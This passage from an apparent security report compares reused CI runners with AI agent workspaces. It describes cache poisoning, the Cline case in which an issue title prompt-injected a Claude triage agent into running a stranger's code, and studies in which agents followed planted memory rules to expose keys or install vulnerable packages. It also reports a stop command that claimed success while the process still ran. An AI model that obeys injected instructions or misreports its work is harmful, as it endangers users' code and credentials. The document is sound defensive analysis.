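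### What outlives the machine

Jobs exchange much of their data through services outside the runner, and destroying the runner doesn't affect those services. In the Firebase and Orbit workflows, for example, an artifact that GitHub stored carried a stranger's text into a job with access to secrets.

Image registries can have the same effect. They store container images, the saved file systems that containers start from. If job A can replace an image that job B uses, job B's container is new but already includes job A's changes. A workflow can avoid this by specifying the image with a hash of its contents, since a changed image has a different hash. The disk image that an operator uses to create new virtual machines needs at least as much protection, because a change to it reaches every later job.

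A fresh machine usually has the same network access as the one it replaces, and that access was the danger in the DeepSpeed case. Destroying the machine doesn't remove credentials that a job has already copied. It may also make the theft harder to notice, because it deletes the machine's own logs. GitHub recommends sending the runner's logs to outside storage before relying on ephemeral runners in production.

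### Cache poisoning

Starting every job on an empty machine makes builds slower, so projects store downloaded libraries in a cache on GitHub's servers. A job saves an archive of files under a name called a key. The key often includes a hash of the file that lists the project's library versions, so it changes when that file does. When a later job uses the same key, GitHub sends the archive and the job unpacks it.

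The hash doesn't protect the libraries, because the job that saves the archive sets the key and GitHub doesn't check that the contents match it. In cache poisoning, a low-trust job saves altered libraries under the key that a release job will request, and the release job then unpacks them onto its fresh machine.

Khan's *Cacheract*, published with a demonstration tool in December 2024, shows that unpacking an archive can overwrite any file that the job's account can change. Besides libraries, this includes source code and scripts that the job is about to run. Each job that loads a poisoned entry can also poison other entries, so the tool can persist even if every machine is discarded after one job. Khan estimated that it could survive this way for months, provided that some job loaded its entry at least every seven days.

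Khan tested the idea on an example project whose release job had several protections. The vulnerable workflow ran code from pull requests, but its GITHUB_TOKEN had no permissions. The release job used a deployment environment and published a signed record of the commit it had built. The released package still contained a file that wasn't in that commit. The record correctly named the commit and the workflow, but it didn't cover what the workflow had loaded from the cache.

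Removing the token's permissions made no difference because GitHub gives every job a separate credential for the cache, regardless of the permissions in the workflow file. GitHub acknowledged this in a 2026 discussion of cache isolation. A maintainer who had restricted the token might reasonably have thought the job harmless.

GitHub separates caches by branch. An ordinary fork pull request can save cache entries only for itself, so job A in the running example couldn't poison job B's cache. The danger came from workflows that run in the context of the project's main branch but act on something a stranger supplied, such as a comment or an issue.

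Attackers were already using the technique when Khan released the tool. After an attack on Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision software, the maintainers published a new release that still contained the backdoor. Khan advises projects to use caches for tests but not for releases, because saving a few minutes is not worth the risk there.

Caches can also leak data in the other direction, from a project to a fork. GitHub's *Dependency caching* warns projects not to store secrets in a cache, because a pull request from a fork can restore the cache's contents.

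### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of users. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

adnanthekhan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a stranger could have used this to reach Cline's releases. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. A title written as an instruction could persuade the agent to install a package that ran the stranger's code, an attack known as prompt injection. The job's GITHUB_TOKEN could do little, and the only secret the job held directly was a key for Anthropic's service.

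But the job ran in the context of the main branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version. That workflow loaded its libraries from the cache and had the credentials for publishing. The stranger's code could have replaced the cached libraries, which the workflow would then have loaded for the next nightly release.

A later job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, so the genuine entry had to be removed before a poisoned one could replace it. Since November 2025, GitHub had been removing older entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded its size limit, instead of once a day. Khan thought poisoning had been much harder before that change.

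Cline's main release workflow didn't use the cache, and it required a maintainer's approval. These precautions weren't enough, because the nightly credentials could also publish the main version. Two of the sites that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a particular extension. On npm, both versions of Cline's command-line tool belonged to the same package.

Khan tested only the prompt injection. He used a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the code on every attempt. He reported the problem on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the route through the cache and says the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

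Someone else may have used this attack first. Khan found failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces his tool leaves. On 10 February an anonymous sender told him they had working credentials for publishing Cline. The company replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials.

It had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the token that was still exposed to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. The version was available for about eight hours. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the incident as low severity because nothing else in the package had changed, but someone could have used the same token to publish something far worse.

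Khan presumes that this person exploited the flaw he reported, which is plausible but unproven. The case is firm evidence that the route existed and that someone misused a publishing token, but weaker evidence that the token was stolen through the cache.

The route fits the definition of task leakage. A cache entry survived the triage job, and the release job, which had more authority, used it. Cline's developers had allowed the agent to answer issues, but not to choose the libraries for a release. Destroying the machine after each job would have left the poisoned entry in place.

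Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials that GitHub Actions obtains for the release job, so there is no lasting token to steal or forget to revoke. But a poisoned cache could still bring hostile code into the release job, and that code could publish while the job runs, much as the attackers did when they hijacked TanStack's release workflow in May 2026.

The following month GitHub closed the most direct route. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow can no longer write to the main branch's cache if it runs in that branch's context and someone other than a collaborator can trigger it. Cline's triage workflow met both conditions. Under this rule, it could still have loaded files from the cache, but trying to save any would have produced a warning.

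Workflows that run on a schedule or when a collaborator adds code can still write to that cache. If one of them installs a compromised library, the library's code can poison an entry that a later release job loads. A release job that loads nothing from the cache avoids this.

### Steps that share a token

A fresh machine does not separate the steps of a single job, which share one GITHUB_TOKEN. Granite, the modified runner that Moazen and colleagues built, limits what each step can do with the token.

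Before a step starts, Granite gives it a temporary identifier in place of the real token, which stays with a controller in a separate container. When the step sends a request to GitHub, the controller works out which permission the request needs and checks it against the step's policy. If the policy allows the request, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. When the step ends, Granite cancels the identifier and kills all processes started since the step began, without relying on a label to find them.

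Granite can first run a workflow without blocking anything and record the permissions each step uses, which gives developers a starting point for the policies. A developer then reviews the record, because a malicious action's requests would be in it too.

The researchers ran 48 jobs from 46 projects to see whether this broke existing workflows. Thirty-nine succeeded on both Granite and GitHub's normal runner, and eight failed on both. One failed only on Granite because it needed the host's Docker service, which Granite blocks to keep steps from reaching the controller.

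The team also reproduced ten attacks in which a compromised action misused its job's permissions. All ten worked on the normal runner and none worked on Granite. In a typical job with excess permissions, six steps had write access and only one needed it, so Granite removed that access from about 83% of the steps. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite.

That overhead is modest, but Granite protects only the GITHUB_TOKEN. A step can still steal a publishing password that the job holds, or alter a file that a later step commits using that later step's permission. The cache credential is also separate from the GITHUB_TOKEN, so Granite's policies would not have stopped Cline's triage job from poisoning the cache.

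### What fresh machines cost

The added machine time depends heavily on which jobs get a fresh machine. Suppose each fresh machine takes two minutes to start and three more to download what a reused machine would already have. If the project in the earlier example runs 360 ordinary jobs a day as well as its 40 privileged ones, fresh machines for all 400 would add about 33 machine-hours a day, compared with a little over three for the privileged jobs alone.

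The cheaper option still keeps job A's leftovers away from job B, because job B never runs on a machine that job A has used. PyTorch does this, using fresh machines for releases and shared ones for many tests.

Keeping machines ready in advance reduces the wait but means paying for idle ones. A user who commented on issue 510 needed about 16 parallel jobs to keep builds under 20 minutes, and called keeping 16 machines running all the time "a huge waste of money". IREE found that machines started on demand could also sit idle while the project kept paying for them, if they failed to register because of an error at GitHub, for example.

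Providing a fresh machine for each job is harder when hardware is scarce. An operator can't create another GPU when a job arrives, and a physical machine can't run jobs while it is being wiped. IREE ran its GPU jobs on single-use virtual machines, but its automatic scaling measured only CPU use, so it had to keep a fixed number of these machines.

Very large organisations can also hit GitHub's limits on automated requests, because every single-use runner needs its own registration. A user in Lightrun's *Don't Remove Support to --once* estimated the limit at 2,500 jobs an hour with a personal access token and 6,250 with a GitHub App. Most open-source projects run far fewer jobs than that.

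Requiring approval for every outside contributor's pull requests uses no machine time, but it would not have helped Cline, because a stranger only had to open an issue.

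## How agent workspaces are reused between tasks

Cline's triage agent ran as an ordinary CI job. Many other AI agents work in environments their vendors designed for them, and some of these stay in use after a task ends. An agent workspace is the machine, container or directory in which an agent runs commands and edits files. A session is one agent task, from the request to the end of its process.

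The closest documented parallel to a reused CI runner is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lets a company run cloud sessions on its own machines. Anthropic calls this setup a self-hosted environment. It calls the program that executes the sessions a runner and likens it to a self-hosted CI runner. The feature is in public beta on the Team and Enterprise plans and is off by default. Anthropic's documentation describes what can pass from one session to another, but it covers the software's behaviour and risks, not actual attacks.

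### From the queue to the runner's exit

A session goes through these steps:

1. A developer starts a session and chooses the company's environment. Anthropic's servers put the session in a queue.
2. A runner with free capacity claims the session. If this is the runner's first session, the runner locks to the session's owner, normally the developer's account.
3. The runner fetches the repository and starts a Claude Code process to do the work.
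4. The runner keeps contacting Anthropic while the session is active. If it stops for about 60 seconds, it loses its claim, and Anthropic can later give the session to another runner.
5. When its sessions have finished, the runner exits by default.

The lock lasts until the runner exits, so a single run never serves two owners. The runner doesn't have to delete one owner's files before serving another, because it exits first and the company's systems can then restart it on a fresh disk.

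The company has to provide that fresh disk because, as with GitHub's ephemeral runners, the end of a registration doesn't wipe the machine. One of Anthropic's sample setups uses Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a settings file. After each exit, Docker restarts the runner in the same container, with its files intact. The restarted runner has no owner yet, so a different developer's session could run next on a disk that still holds the previous developer's files. Anthropic recommends this setup only for evaluation.

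### How one container serves several sessions

With the default settings, a runner handles one session and exits. Two settings change this:

- **Capacity** is the number of sessions a runner can handle at once. The default is one, but Anthropic's sample setups for Kubernetes and Docker Compose use four.
- **Drain grace** is how long the runner waits for more work from the same owner after its last session finishes. The default is zero, and Anthropic allows up to seven days.

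A positive drain grace lets sessions follow one another in the same container. Higher capacity can do the same even when the drain grace is zero, because a runner with an active session keeps accepting its owner's work. Suppose a developer's first session runs from 9:00 to 11:00, the second runs from 10:30 to 13:00, and the third starts at 12:30. The runner is never empty, so the third session starts in a container that may still hold files from the first, which ended 90 minutes earlier.

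Idle sessions can keep a container running longer. By default, a session keeps its place on the runner after the agent finishes responding, so the developer can send another message. An operator can set a time limit after which the runner releases idle sessions.

Newer versions also let the operator delay that release, by default for up to a day, while programs started by the session finish. Developers who wanted Bazel's server to survive between CI jobs used workarounds to meet much the same need. To extend the delay, a script outside the session has to keep updating a file. Anthropic advises putting that file where sessions can't write to it, since otherwise a session could delay its own release.

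Anthropic's beta announcement, *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, says that each session has its own checkout, so work stays isolated between developers and accounts. But all of a runner's sessions use the same operating-system account, so separate directories don't by themselves stop one session from reading another's files.

### What a later session can find

A session may leave a background process running. When Claude Code's runner stops a session, it ends the commands still in progress but does not signal a process that has outlived the shell command that started it. GitHub's runner, by contrast, searches for leftover processes by their label. Anthropic relies on the operator to destroy the container, which is more dependable if each session has its own container. In a shared container, the process can keep running during the owner's next session.

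Files can also survive in the repository's directory. When its capacity is one, the runner keeps a copy of each repository and reuses it if a later session runs on the same disk. It restores the files that git tracks but never deletes untracked ones, so it undoes an agent's changes to an existing build script but leaves any new script the agent created. GitHub's actions/checkout deletes untracked files by default.

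At higher capacities, each session works in a separate copy of the code, which the runner deletes afterwards.

The conversation can also stay on the disk. The runner saves a transcript and any files the developer uploaded in a separate directory for each session, which it doesn't delete by default. Any later session on that disk can read it. A CI log might contain a password that a command printed by mistake, but a transcript also includes what the developer told the agent, perhaps about an unreleased product or a customer's problem.

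An operator can configure the runner to delete these directories when sessions end. The directories remain if the runner is killed first, and the setting doesn't cover files the agent wrote elsewhere, such as in the system's temporary directory.

Leakage could also occur through the agent's settings. When the runner starts, it copies the host machine's Claude Code settings, including permission rules and general instructions, and gives them to every session. If a session could edit the originals, its changes would presumably reach later sessions once the runner restarted on the same disk. The .env file of GitHub's runner has the same weakness. Anthropic advises making the originals read-only to sessions.

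Claude Code can also save notes from one session for use in later ones, a feature called auto memory. Anthropic turns it off by default in self-hosted environments, except for sessions started through Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude work from Slack. For lasting instructions, Anthropic recommends a file in the repository or in the image used to create the runners. People can review changes to that file before an agent uses it.

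### When one owner is several people

Claude Tag weakens the owner lock. A session that starts in a Slack channel has no user account attached, so the Claude Tag agent that started it is its owner. All of that agent's channel sessions have the same owner, whoever wrote the messages. Anthropic acknowledges that a runner with a capacity above one or a positive drain grace can serve sessions started by different people.

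Suppose someone in the finance team asks Claude in Slack to analyse a salary file, and a contractor later asks Claude to fix a script. If both sessions run on the same machine, the contractor's session may be able to read the finance team's transcript, even though neither person has done anything wrong.

Many more people than the company's developers may be able to start such sessions. If an administrator has connected Slack channels to the environment, the default setting lets anyone in the Slack workspace start one, even without a Claude account. Anthropic advises companies to keep data and credentials off a runner unless all these people are allowed to read them.

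Even sessions started by one person can warrant different levels of trust. A developer might ask Claude to examine a stranger's pull request in the morning and prepare a release in the afternoon. The pull request could contain instructions that mislead the agent, as an issue title could at Cline. Both sessions have the same owner, so the lock doesn't separate them.

### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic's main advice for production is to give each session a fresh container and destroy it afterwards, with a capacity of one and no grace period for draining. This removes leftover processes, files and transcripts together, and it works even when many people share one owner.

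A fresh container normally has to download the repository again, which can be slow if the repository is large. Anthropic describes two ways to avoid most of the wait. One is to put a copy of the repository in the container image, so that every session starts with the code but nothing from earlier sessions. The other is to keep the copy on a persistent disk, which Anthropic recommends only for runners locked in advance to one user's account. The image is safer because it doesn't preserve anything from that user's earlier sessions.

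Running each session in its own container doesn't protect the environment secret, the credential runners use to join the environment. Anyone who has the secret can register a runner and pick up any session in the queue. If a company keeps a fixed fleet of runners, the secret is on every machine that runs sessions, where any session's code can read it. The owner lock doesn't prevent this attack, because a rogue runner could claim another owner's session. The attack is very similar to the theft of registration credentials in CI.

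Anthropic's alternative is to start runners on demand. A separate program, called the orchestrator, keeps the environment secret on a machine that runs no sessions. When a session is waiting, the orchestrator gives a new runner a work order, which is a credential that can register only one runner and then expires. GitHub's just-in-time runners work in much the same way.

The orchestrator starts each runner with a script supplied by the company. Anthropic points out that if the script starts the runner on the orchestrator's machine, the session runs on the same machine as the environment secret. The script should therefore start the runner on another machine.

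Agents also need credentials for their work, for example to access a company's cloud storage. Anthropic advises against putting broad, long-lived credentials in the image, where every session could use them. A company can instead write a wrapper script that launches Claude Code. In Anthropic's example, the script reads the developer's identity from the session's token, exchanges it for short-lived credentials, and then starts Claude Code with them.

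This limits each session to what its developer needs, but each session still needs its own container, because another session in a shared container might find the credentials before they expire. Sessions started by a bot or shared agent don't carry a person's identity, so the example script rejects them. A company that wants to support these sessions has to decide what access to give them.

Some credentials have to be available to the session. If a company pays for Claude through its own Amazon or Google cloud account, Claude Code needs a credential to call the model, and the commands it runs can read that credential too. Anthropic recommends using an identity that can only call the model.

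Before a session starts, the runner also checks the settings stored in each repository for permission to write outside the session's workspace, environment variables, and attempts to turn off the sandbox that restricts the agent's commands. On a shared disk, permission to write outside the workspace could let one session change another session's files.

By default, the runner logs a warning about such settings and starts the session anyway. An operator can configure it to refuse the session instead. Even then, the check doesn't cover some settings that can start programs, including the repository's hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at certain points.

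### GitHub's agents

With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project describes a task in a text file and an AI agent carries it out in a GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub says that self-hosted runners persist between these jobs and that workflows should clean up after themselves. It recommends using the runner's temporary directory, which the runner empties, because files in the system's shared temporary directory, /tmp, can remain between jobs.

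The guide *Running GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) on self-hosted runners* explains why these workflows are difficult to run on a self-hosted machine that jobs share. GitHub designed them for its own hosted machines, where every job has a virtual machine to itself, so each workflow uses a fixed directory in /tmp and refers to it about 80 times. Jobs on one machine also share the Docker service and the directories in the user's home where Copilot and Claude keep their settings.

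The guide is for gh sr, a tool that puts each runner in its own container and resets parts of that container before and after every job. The reset stops any leftover inner containers and deletes the fixed directory. The guide describes the cache of Docker images as the only state that survives, but the reset steps it lists don't include the home directory. Because the outer container stays in use, an operator should check whether the agents' settings disappear.

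GitHub splits an agentic workflow into several jobs. The job that carries out the agent's requests, such as opening an issue, runs on a GitHub-hosted machine by default, even if the agent worked on a self-hosted one. This keeps the job that can change the project away from anything the agent left behind. A project can choose to run all the jobs on its own machines, but it would then need to provide that separation itself.

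If a project turns on threat detection, another job checks the agent's output for signs of an attack. By default, that job uses the same runner as the agent job. If the project reuses its machine, something the agent left there could interfere with the check. GitHub lets projects select another runner for the check and suggests doing so for internet access or lower cost, but security may be a better reason.

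GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, has a safer default. According to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), each task starts a new development environment, normally on a GitHub-hosted machine. The agent reuses a machine from an earlier task only if the organisation has chosen a runner that allows it.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* (2025) announced that the agent could run on an organisation's own machines through Actions Runner Controller, which normally gives each job a new container. At first, a setup file in each repository selected the runner. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to choose the runner for all repositories and lock that choice. If they lock it, editing a repository's file can no longer move the agent to a reused machine.

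### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is an Anthropic service for companies that build their own agents. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes the version that runs on Anthropic's machines. Several sessions can use the same environment, but they share only its configuration, not files. Each session gets a fresh Linux container.

State still persists within a session. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service stores the conversation and the state of the sandbox so that a session can resume after a pause. The fresh container therefore protects only against leakage between sessions. If a company uses one session to process emails from many customers, something in the first email could affect how the agent handles the rest.

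Companies can also run the agent's commands on their own machines while Anthropic runs the model. The quickstart in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets up one always-on worker, a program that carries out the commands, and gives it a single working directory. Anthropic also supports a separate sandbox for each session, for companies that need a fresh file system or stronger isolation.

Anthropic's *Security model* for this arrangement makes the customer responsible for separating sessions that share a file system. Anthropic recommends considering a separate environment for each trust boundary if the agent runs untrusted code. Anthropic stores agents' long-term memories on its own servers, and the worker makes a local copy for each session that uses them. The worker normally deletes the copy, but a crash can leave it behind, and the customer then has to delete it.

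Agent sessions in separate sandboxes may still share a credential. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* included a script that started a fresh container for each session but passed the environment's key into all of them. The newer security guidance describes a separate secret for each session, which the worker uses instead of that key. Each container should receive only its own session's secret.

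### OpenAI Codex cloud

In Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, a setup script installs the software a task needs before the agent starts work. OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts, so a project can download a private library without giving the agent the password for it. The agent also has no internet access by default.

To save time, Codex keeps a cached copy of the prepared container. *Codex CLI in Docker* (Vaughan, 2026) says the cache lasts 12 hours, or less if someone changes the setup script or the secrets. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. Teams can add a maintenance script to update the code and its libraries. According to *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026), this script runs after Codex restores the cache.

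If the setup script copies a password into a settings file, removing the original secret might not remove the copy. The agent could then read the password, and the shared cache might carry it into other users' tasks. This is an inference from how the cache works, not a reported flaw. Teams can avoid the risk by deleting such files at the end of setup.

OpenAI also lets developers use their own environments to run agents built with its Agents API. It warns that agents in the same environment can access the same files and credentials, and advises developers to isolate environments by user or workload.

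### Workspaces meant to persist

Some products keep a workspace on purpose. A Sprite, from the cloud company Fly.io, is a Linux machine that keeps its files between uses, so an agent can return to a project and find its tools already installed. The user can save a checkpoint of the machine and restore it later. Restoring a checkpoint undoes only the changes made after it was saved, so an unwanted file that was already there remains.

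Daytona offers something similar. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes Daytona's sandboxes as long-running and says that users can pause them and restore their full state. In either product, leftover state is intentional, and it causes little trouble if the same person keeps using the workspace for related work. It becomes dangerous when a task with different trust or authority uses the same workspace.

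The word "session" can also wrongly suggest separation. Cloudflare lets developers create several sessions inside one sandbox, but warns that they aren't a security boundary between users because they share files and processes. By contrast, each session in Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents has its own container.

The table compares the main products under the arrangements described above. "Nothing" refers only to the machine, since an agent may have changed a repository or another outside service.

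| Product and arrangement | What survives a task | Who can inherit it | How it is reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, self-hosted, one session per container | Nothing | Nobody | The operator destroys the container |
| Claude Code, self-hosted, several sessions per container | Processes, transcripts and other files | The owner's other sessions, which may include other people's through Claude Tag | The runner exits and the operator provides a fresh disk |
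| GitHub Agentic Workflows on a reused runner | Files in /tmp and possibly the home directory | Later jobs on the machine | The workflow or operator cleans up |
| Managed Agents on Anthropic's machines | The sandbox's state | The same session when it resumes | A new session gets a new container |
| Managed Agents with one always-on worker | Files in the working directory, and memory copies after a crash | Later sessions on that worker | The customer cleans up |
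| Codex cloud | The prepared container in the cache | Later tasks in the environment, including other users' on some plans | The cache expires, or someone changes the setup |
| Copilot cloud agent on GitHub's machines | Nothing | Nobody | Each task starts a new environment |
| Sprites | The machine's files | Whoever uses the Sprite next | The user restores a checkpoint or deletes the Sprite |

### When a trusted program uses the agent's files

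A sandbox restricts the agent's own commands, but not a program outside the sandbox that later uses a file the agent wrote. If that program acts on the file with greater authority, the agent doesn't need to break out of its sandbox. The company Pillar Security disclosed flaws of this kind in July 2026.

Anthropic documents a similar risk in Claude Code's self-hosted environments. An operator can add a script that runs after each session, for example to push uncommitted work to the company's repository. The script has the runner's privileges and uses git, which reads settings files that the session could have changed. Those settings can specify programs for git to run and change where it sends code.

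Since version 2.1.280, the runner has overridden several of the dangerous settings whenever git runs in such a script. For example, it turns off the repository's git hooks. But git can still run some other programs named in the files, and the files can still redirect a push. Anthropic therefore advises operators to assume that the session can obtain any credential the script gives to git, and to use a credential that permits only that push.

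A fresh container for each session doesn't solve this problem, because the trusted script reads the file before the operator destroys the container.

A sample script that reminds Claude to save its work has a related weakness. It runs outside the sandbox that restricts Claude's shell commands, and earlier versions used git features that could start a program named in the project's settings. Anthropic changed the script to avoid some of those features but warned that the new version doesn't avoid them all. It told operators who use the sandbox to replace old copies immediately.

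Anthropic reports no attack through either script, and Pillar disclosed flaws rather than known thefts. The Cline case is closer to an actual incident, but the link between the agent and the stolen token is unproven.

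## Does the comparison between runners and agents hold?

The argument for applying the lesson of reused runners to AI agents has four premises:

1. Material that an agent's owner didn't write can steer the agent's task.
2. A later task in the same workspace may hold more authority.
3. State left by the earlier task can affect the later one.
4. Cleanup from inside the workspace is unreliable after a compromise.

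State should therefore not cross a boundary unless someone meant authority to cross it too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, proposes a similar rule that writing information to shared memory may narrow its scope or leave it unchanged, but should never silently widen it.

This conclusion allows a good deal of reuse. Two tasks can share a machine if they have the same permissions and neither has read anything untrustworthy, just as two equally trusted CI jobs can. But there is a reasonable objection to each premise, and agents also differ from CI jobs in ways the argument doesn't cover.

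### One owner, different levels of trust

A reused runner is most dangerous when a stranger's job shares it with the project's own jobs. An agent's workspace may serve only one developer, who has no reason to attack their own work. The owner lock on Anthropic's self-hosted runners partly depends on this assumption.

But the owner doesn't write everything the agent reads. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls indirect prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents. An attacker can put instructions in a repository or a pull request, as one could in an issue title at Cline. A session that follows them still has the same owner, but it no longer does only what the owner asked.

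*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 tests in which a personal-assistant agent came across a hidden instruction to do something harmful straight away. The agent complied in 22.9% of these tests with either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 60.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every test contained an attack, so these figures don't measure how often a developer would meet one, but they show that an owner can't guarantee a session is trustworthy once it has read outside material.

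The objection is sound if the agent has read only the owner's files during the session. Few coding tasks stay limited to those files for long, because looking up an error message or installing a library can expose the agent to text written by strangers.

### What a task can do through a broker

A later task exposes less of its access if its credentials never enter the workspace. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no secrets and supplying only those the task needs, ideally through a credential broker. A broker is a separate service that keeps a credential and either issues short-lived tokens or makes requests for the task.

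Anthropic offers something like this for Claude Code's self-hosted environments: an optional git proxy that removes the need for a GitHub password or key on the session's machine. The session sends its git requests to Anthropic with its own short-lived token, and Anthropic forwards them using the GitHub authorisation of the person who started the session. The proxy covers only the session's repositories, and it accepts pushes to branches but not branch deletions or tag pushes.

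These limits are useful, but a session can still push code. If an operator runs successive sessions on the same machine, a program left by the first could probably send requests through the proxy during the second, since both sessions run under one account. The broker can identify which session a request came from but can't confirm that the developer wanted it.

A leftover credential can also let an agent bypass the broker. Anthropic warns that Claude can use any GitHub credential the session can read, with all the access it grants. When it does, Claude reaches GitHub directly, so the proxy's limits don't apply. If an earlier task saved a personal access token on the disk, a later task may use it without anyone deciding to bypass the broker.

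Even a narrow permission may lead to a broader one. The token that Khan and Stawinski took from a PyTorch test job expired with the job, but it could start a workflow that held much more powerful credentials. For the same reason, an operator has to consider what a task can trigger through a broker.

An agent's authority also includes permission to read data. A broker doesn't stop the agent from reading an earlier session's transcript or a confidential file on the disk. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes collect proprietary code from previous projects as well as cached credentials.

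A broker therefore makes the second premise true less often. If a later task can only read a public repository through the broker, and the workspace contains nothing private, sharing may be harmless. The premise still holds if the task can change what other people will run.

### The case for keeping the machine

The objection to the third premise is that people often want leftover state. Fly.io makes this case for its persistent machines, Sprites, in *Code And Let Live*, a January 2026 post that Willison attributes to Kurt Mackey.

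Mackey points out that developers don't set up a new computer every time they start a feature, and asks why an agent should. Reinstalling a project's libraries is slow enough that companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on ways to save and restore temporary sandboxes. Mackey thinks they could avoid the problem by keeping the same machine between tasks.

Temporary machines also create work for developers. If an agent can't count on finding a file it wrote earlier, its developer has to provide a database or storage service outside the sandbox. Some tasks also outlast a sandbox's time limit, such as one in which an agent on a Sprite wrote documentation by building and testing the examples one at a time.

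An agent that stays on the machine can also maintain what it built. Phoenix.new, an earlier Fly.io project, puts its agent on the same machine as the app it writes. When a user causes an error, the agent sees it in the app's logs and starts investigating. An agent whose machine disappears once the code is finished would need another way to get those logs.

Mackey admits to selling a product, but the benefits of a saved workspace are real. They support the third premise, since a saved workspace can speed up a later task only by affecting it. The dispute is over which tasks should share a workspace.

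Fly.io's answer to that is less radical than its post sounds. *Agents need their own computer* proposes giving each agent a separate Sprite with its own kernel and file system, so an agent that deletes the wrong directory damages only its own machine. A Sprite takes a second or two to create and costs little while idle, so a developer can keep one for feature work and make another for releases. This preserves most of the benefit of persistence while separating the two jobs, as the argument requires. One Sprite per agent wouldn't separate them if the same agent did both.

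Warm checkouts, the saved repository copies that Anthropic recommends only for a single user's runners, fit the same pattern.

Resuming work doesn't always require the old machine. Anthropic's runner can push a session's unfinished work to a branch and resume from that branch later. The code carries over, and people can inspect it, but background processes and saved logins don't carry over. A branch also won't preserve a running application or hours of computation, so an owner who needs those has to keep the machine.

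### Restoring a snapshot from outside

Cleanup from inside a workspace can fail without any attack. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents and found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process was still running. Codex's equivalent worked precisely, and Gemini CLI had none. The paper also found no data left behind after exit in any of 15 runs, but it used only ordinary inspection, which might miss something an attacker had hidden.

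Asking the agent to do the cleaning isn't a good substitute. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the agent was told at the start of each session that it could inspect its saved files and challenge anything suspicious. It didn't delete or correct anything in five later sessions.

Restoring a snapshot avoids this difficulty if the snapshot predates the compromise and the agent can't reach the program that restores it. This is consistent with the premise, which concerns only cleanup from inside. An operator can therefore have both a persistent workspace and a dependable reset.

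Sprites come fairly close. According to *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, the user's code runs in a container, and the software that saves and restores checkpoints runs outside it, in the same virtual machine. An agent would have to break out of the container to tamper with that software. Restoring a checkpoint takes about a second.

The harder part is choosing the right checkpoint. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page at 10:00, the machine saves a checkpoint at 10:15, and the owner discovers the problem at 16:00. Restoring the 10:15 checkpoint brings the problem back. The owner needs a checkpoint from before 10:00, which loses the day's work, and may not know when the agent read the page. Sprites come with a copy of Claude Code that often makes checkpoints without asking, so the most recent ones may well be compromised.

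Scheduled resets also leave a period when data can leak between tasks, as nightly wipes do on a runner. With the weekly schedule that NVIDIA gives as an example for virtual machines, that period could last for days.

The safest snapshot is taken before the agent has done anything. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a study of whether agents save a user's mistaken views, uses this method to separate its tests. Every run starts from the same frozen baseline, which contains the agent's software but nothing from any task. Files can pass from the first conversation to a follow-up within a run, and the program then discards or restores the sandbox. An operator could do the same with real work by deciding in advance which tasks belong to the same run.

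### Notes that an agent treats as instructions

A CI job does nothing with a leftover text file unless a program loads it. An agent may read the file and follow instructions in it, so a sentence can have an effect that only code or settings could have on a runner. But stored text influences a later session only if it enters the model's context, as *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) makes explicit. Some files load automatically at the start of a session. Others matter only if the agent opens them or a search retrieves them.

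In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code and Codex. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with project notes and files of standing instructions, and planted one of three harmful rules in one of the files. The rules were to write code that would expose a private key, to use a software package with known vulnerabilities, and to recommend a particular credit card in any financial advice. They then gave the agent an ordinary task. The table shows how often the agent followed each rule in ten trials.

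| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models never exposed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but this result is only partly reassuring because the model still accepted the instruction. In one set of tests, it copied the rule into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

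The researchers also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle. Haiku's rate for the private key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the third. The first session had left the harmful code in a project file, and Haiku was less cautious the next time with that example to follow. This effect has no counterpart in a compiler, which is no more likely to build bad code after having built some before.

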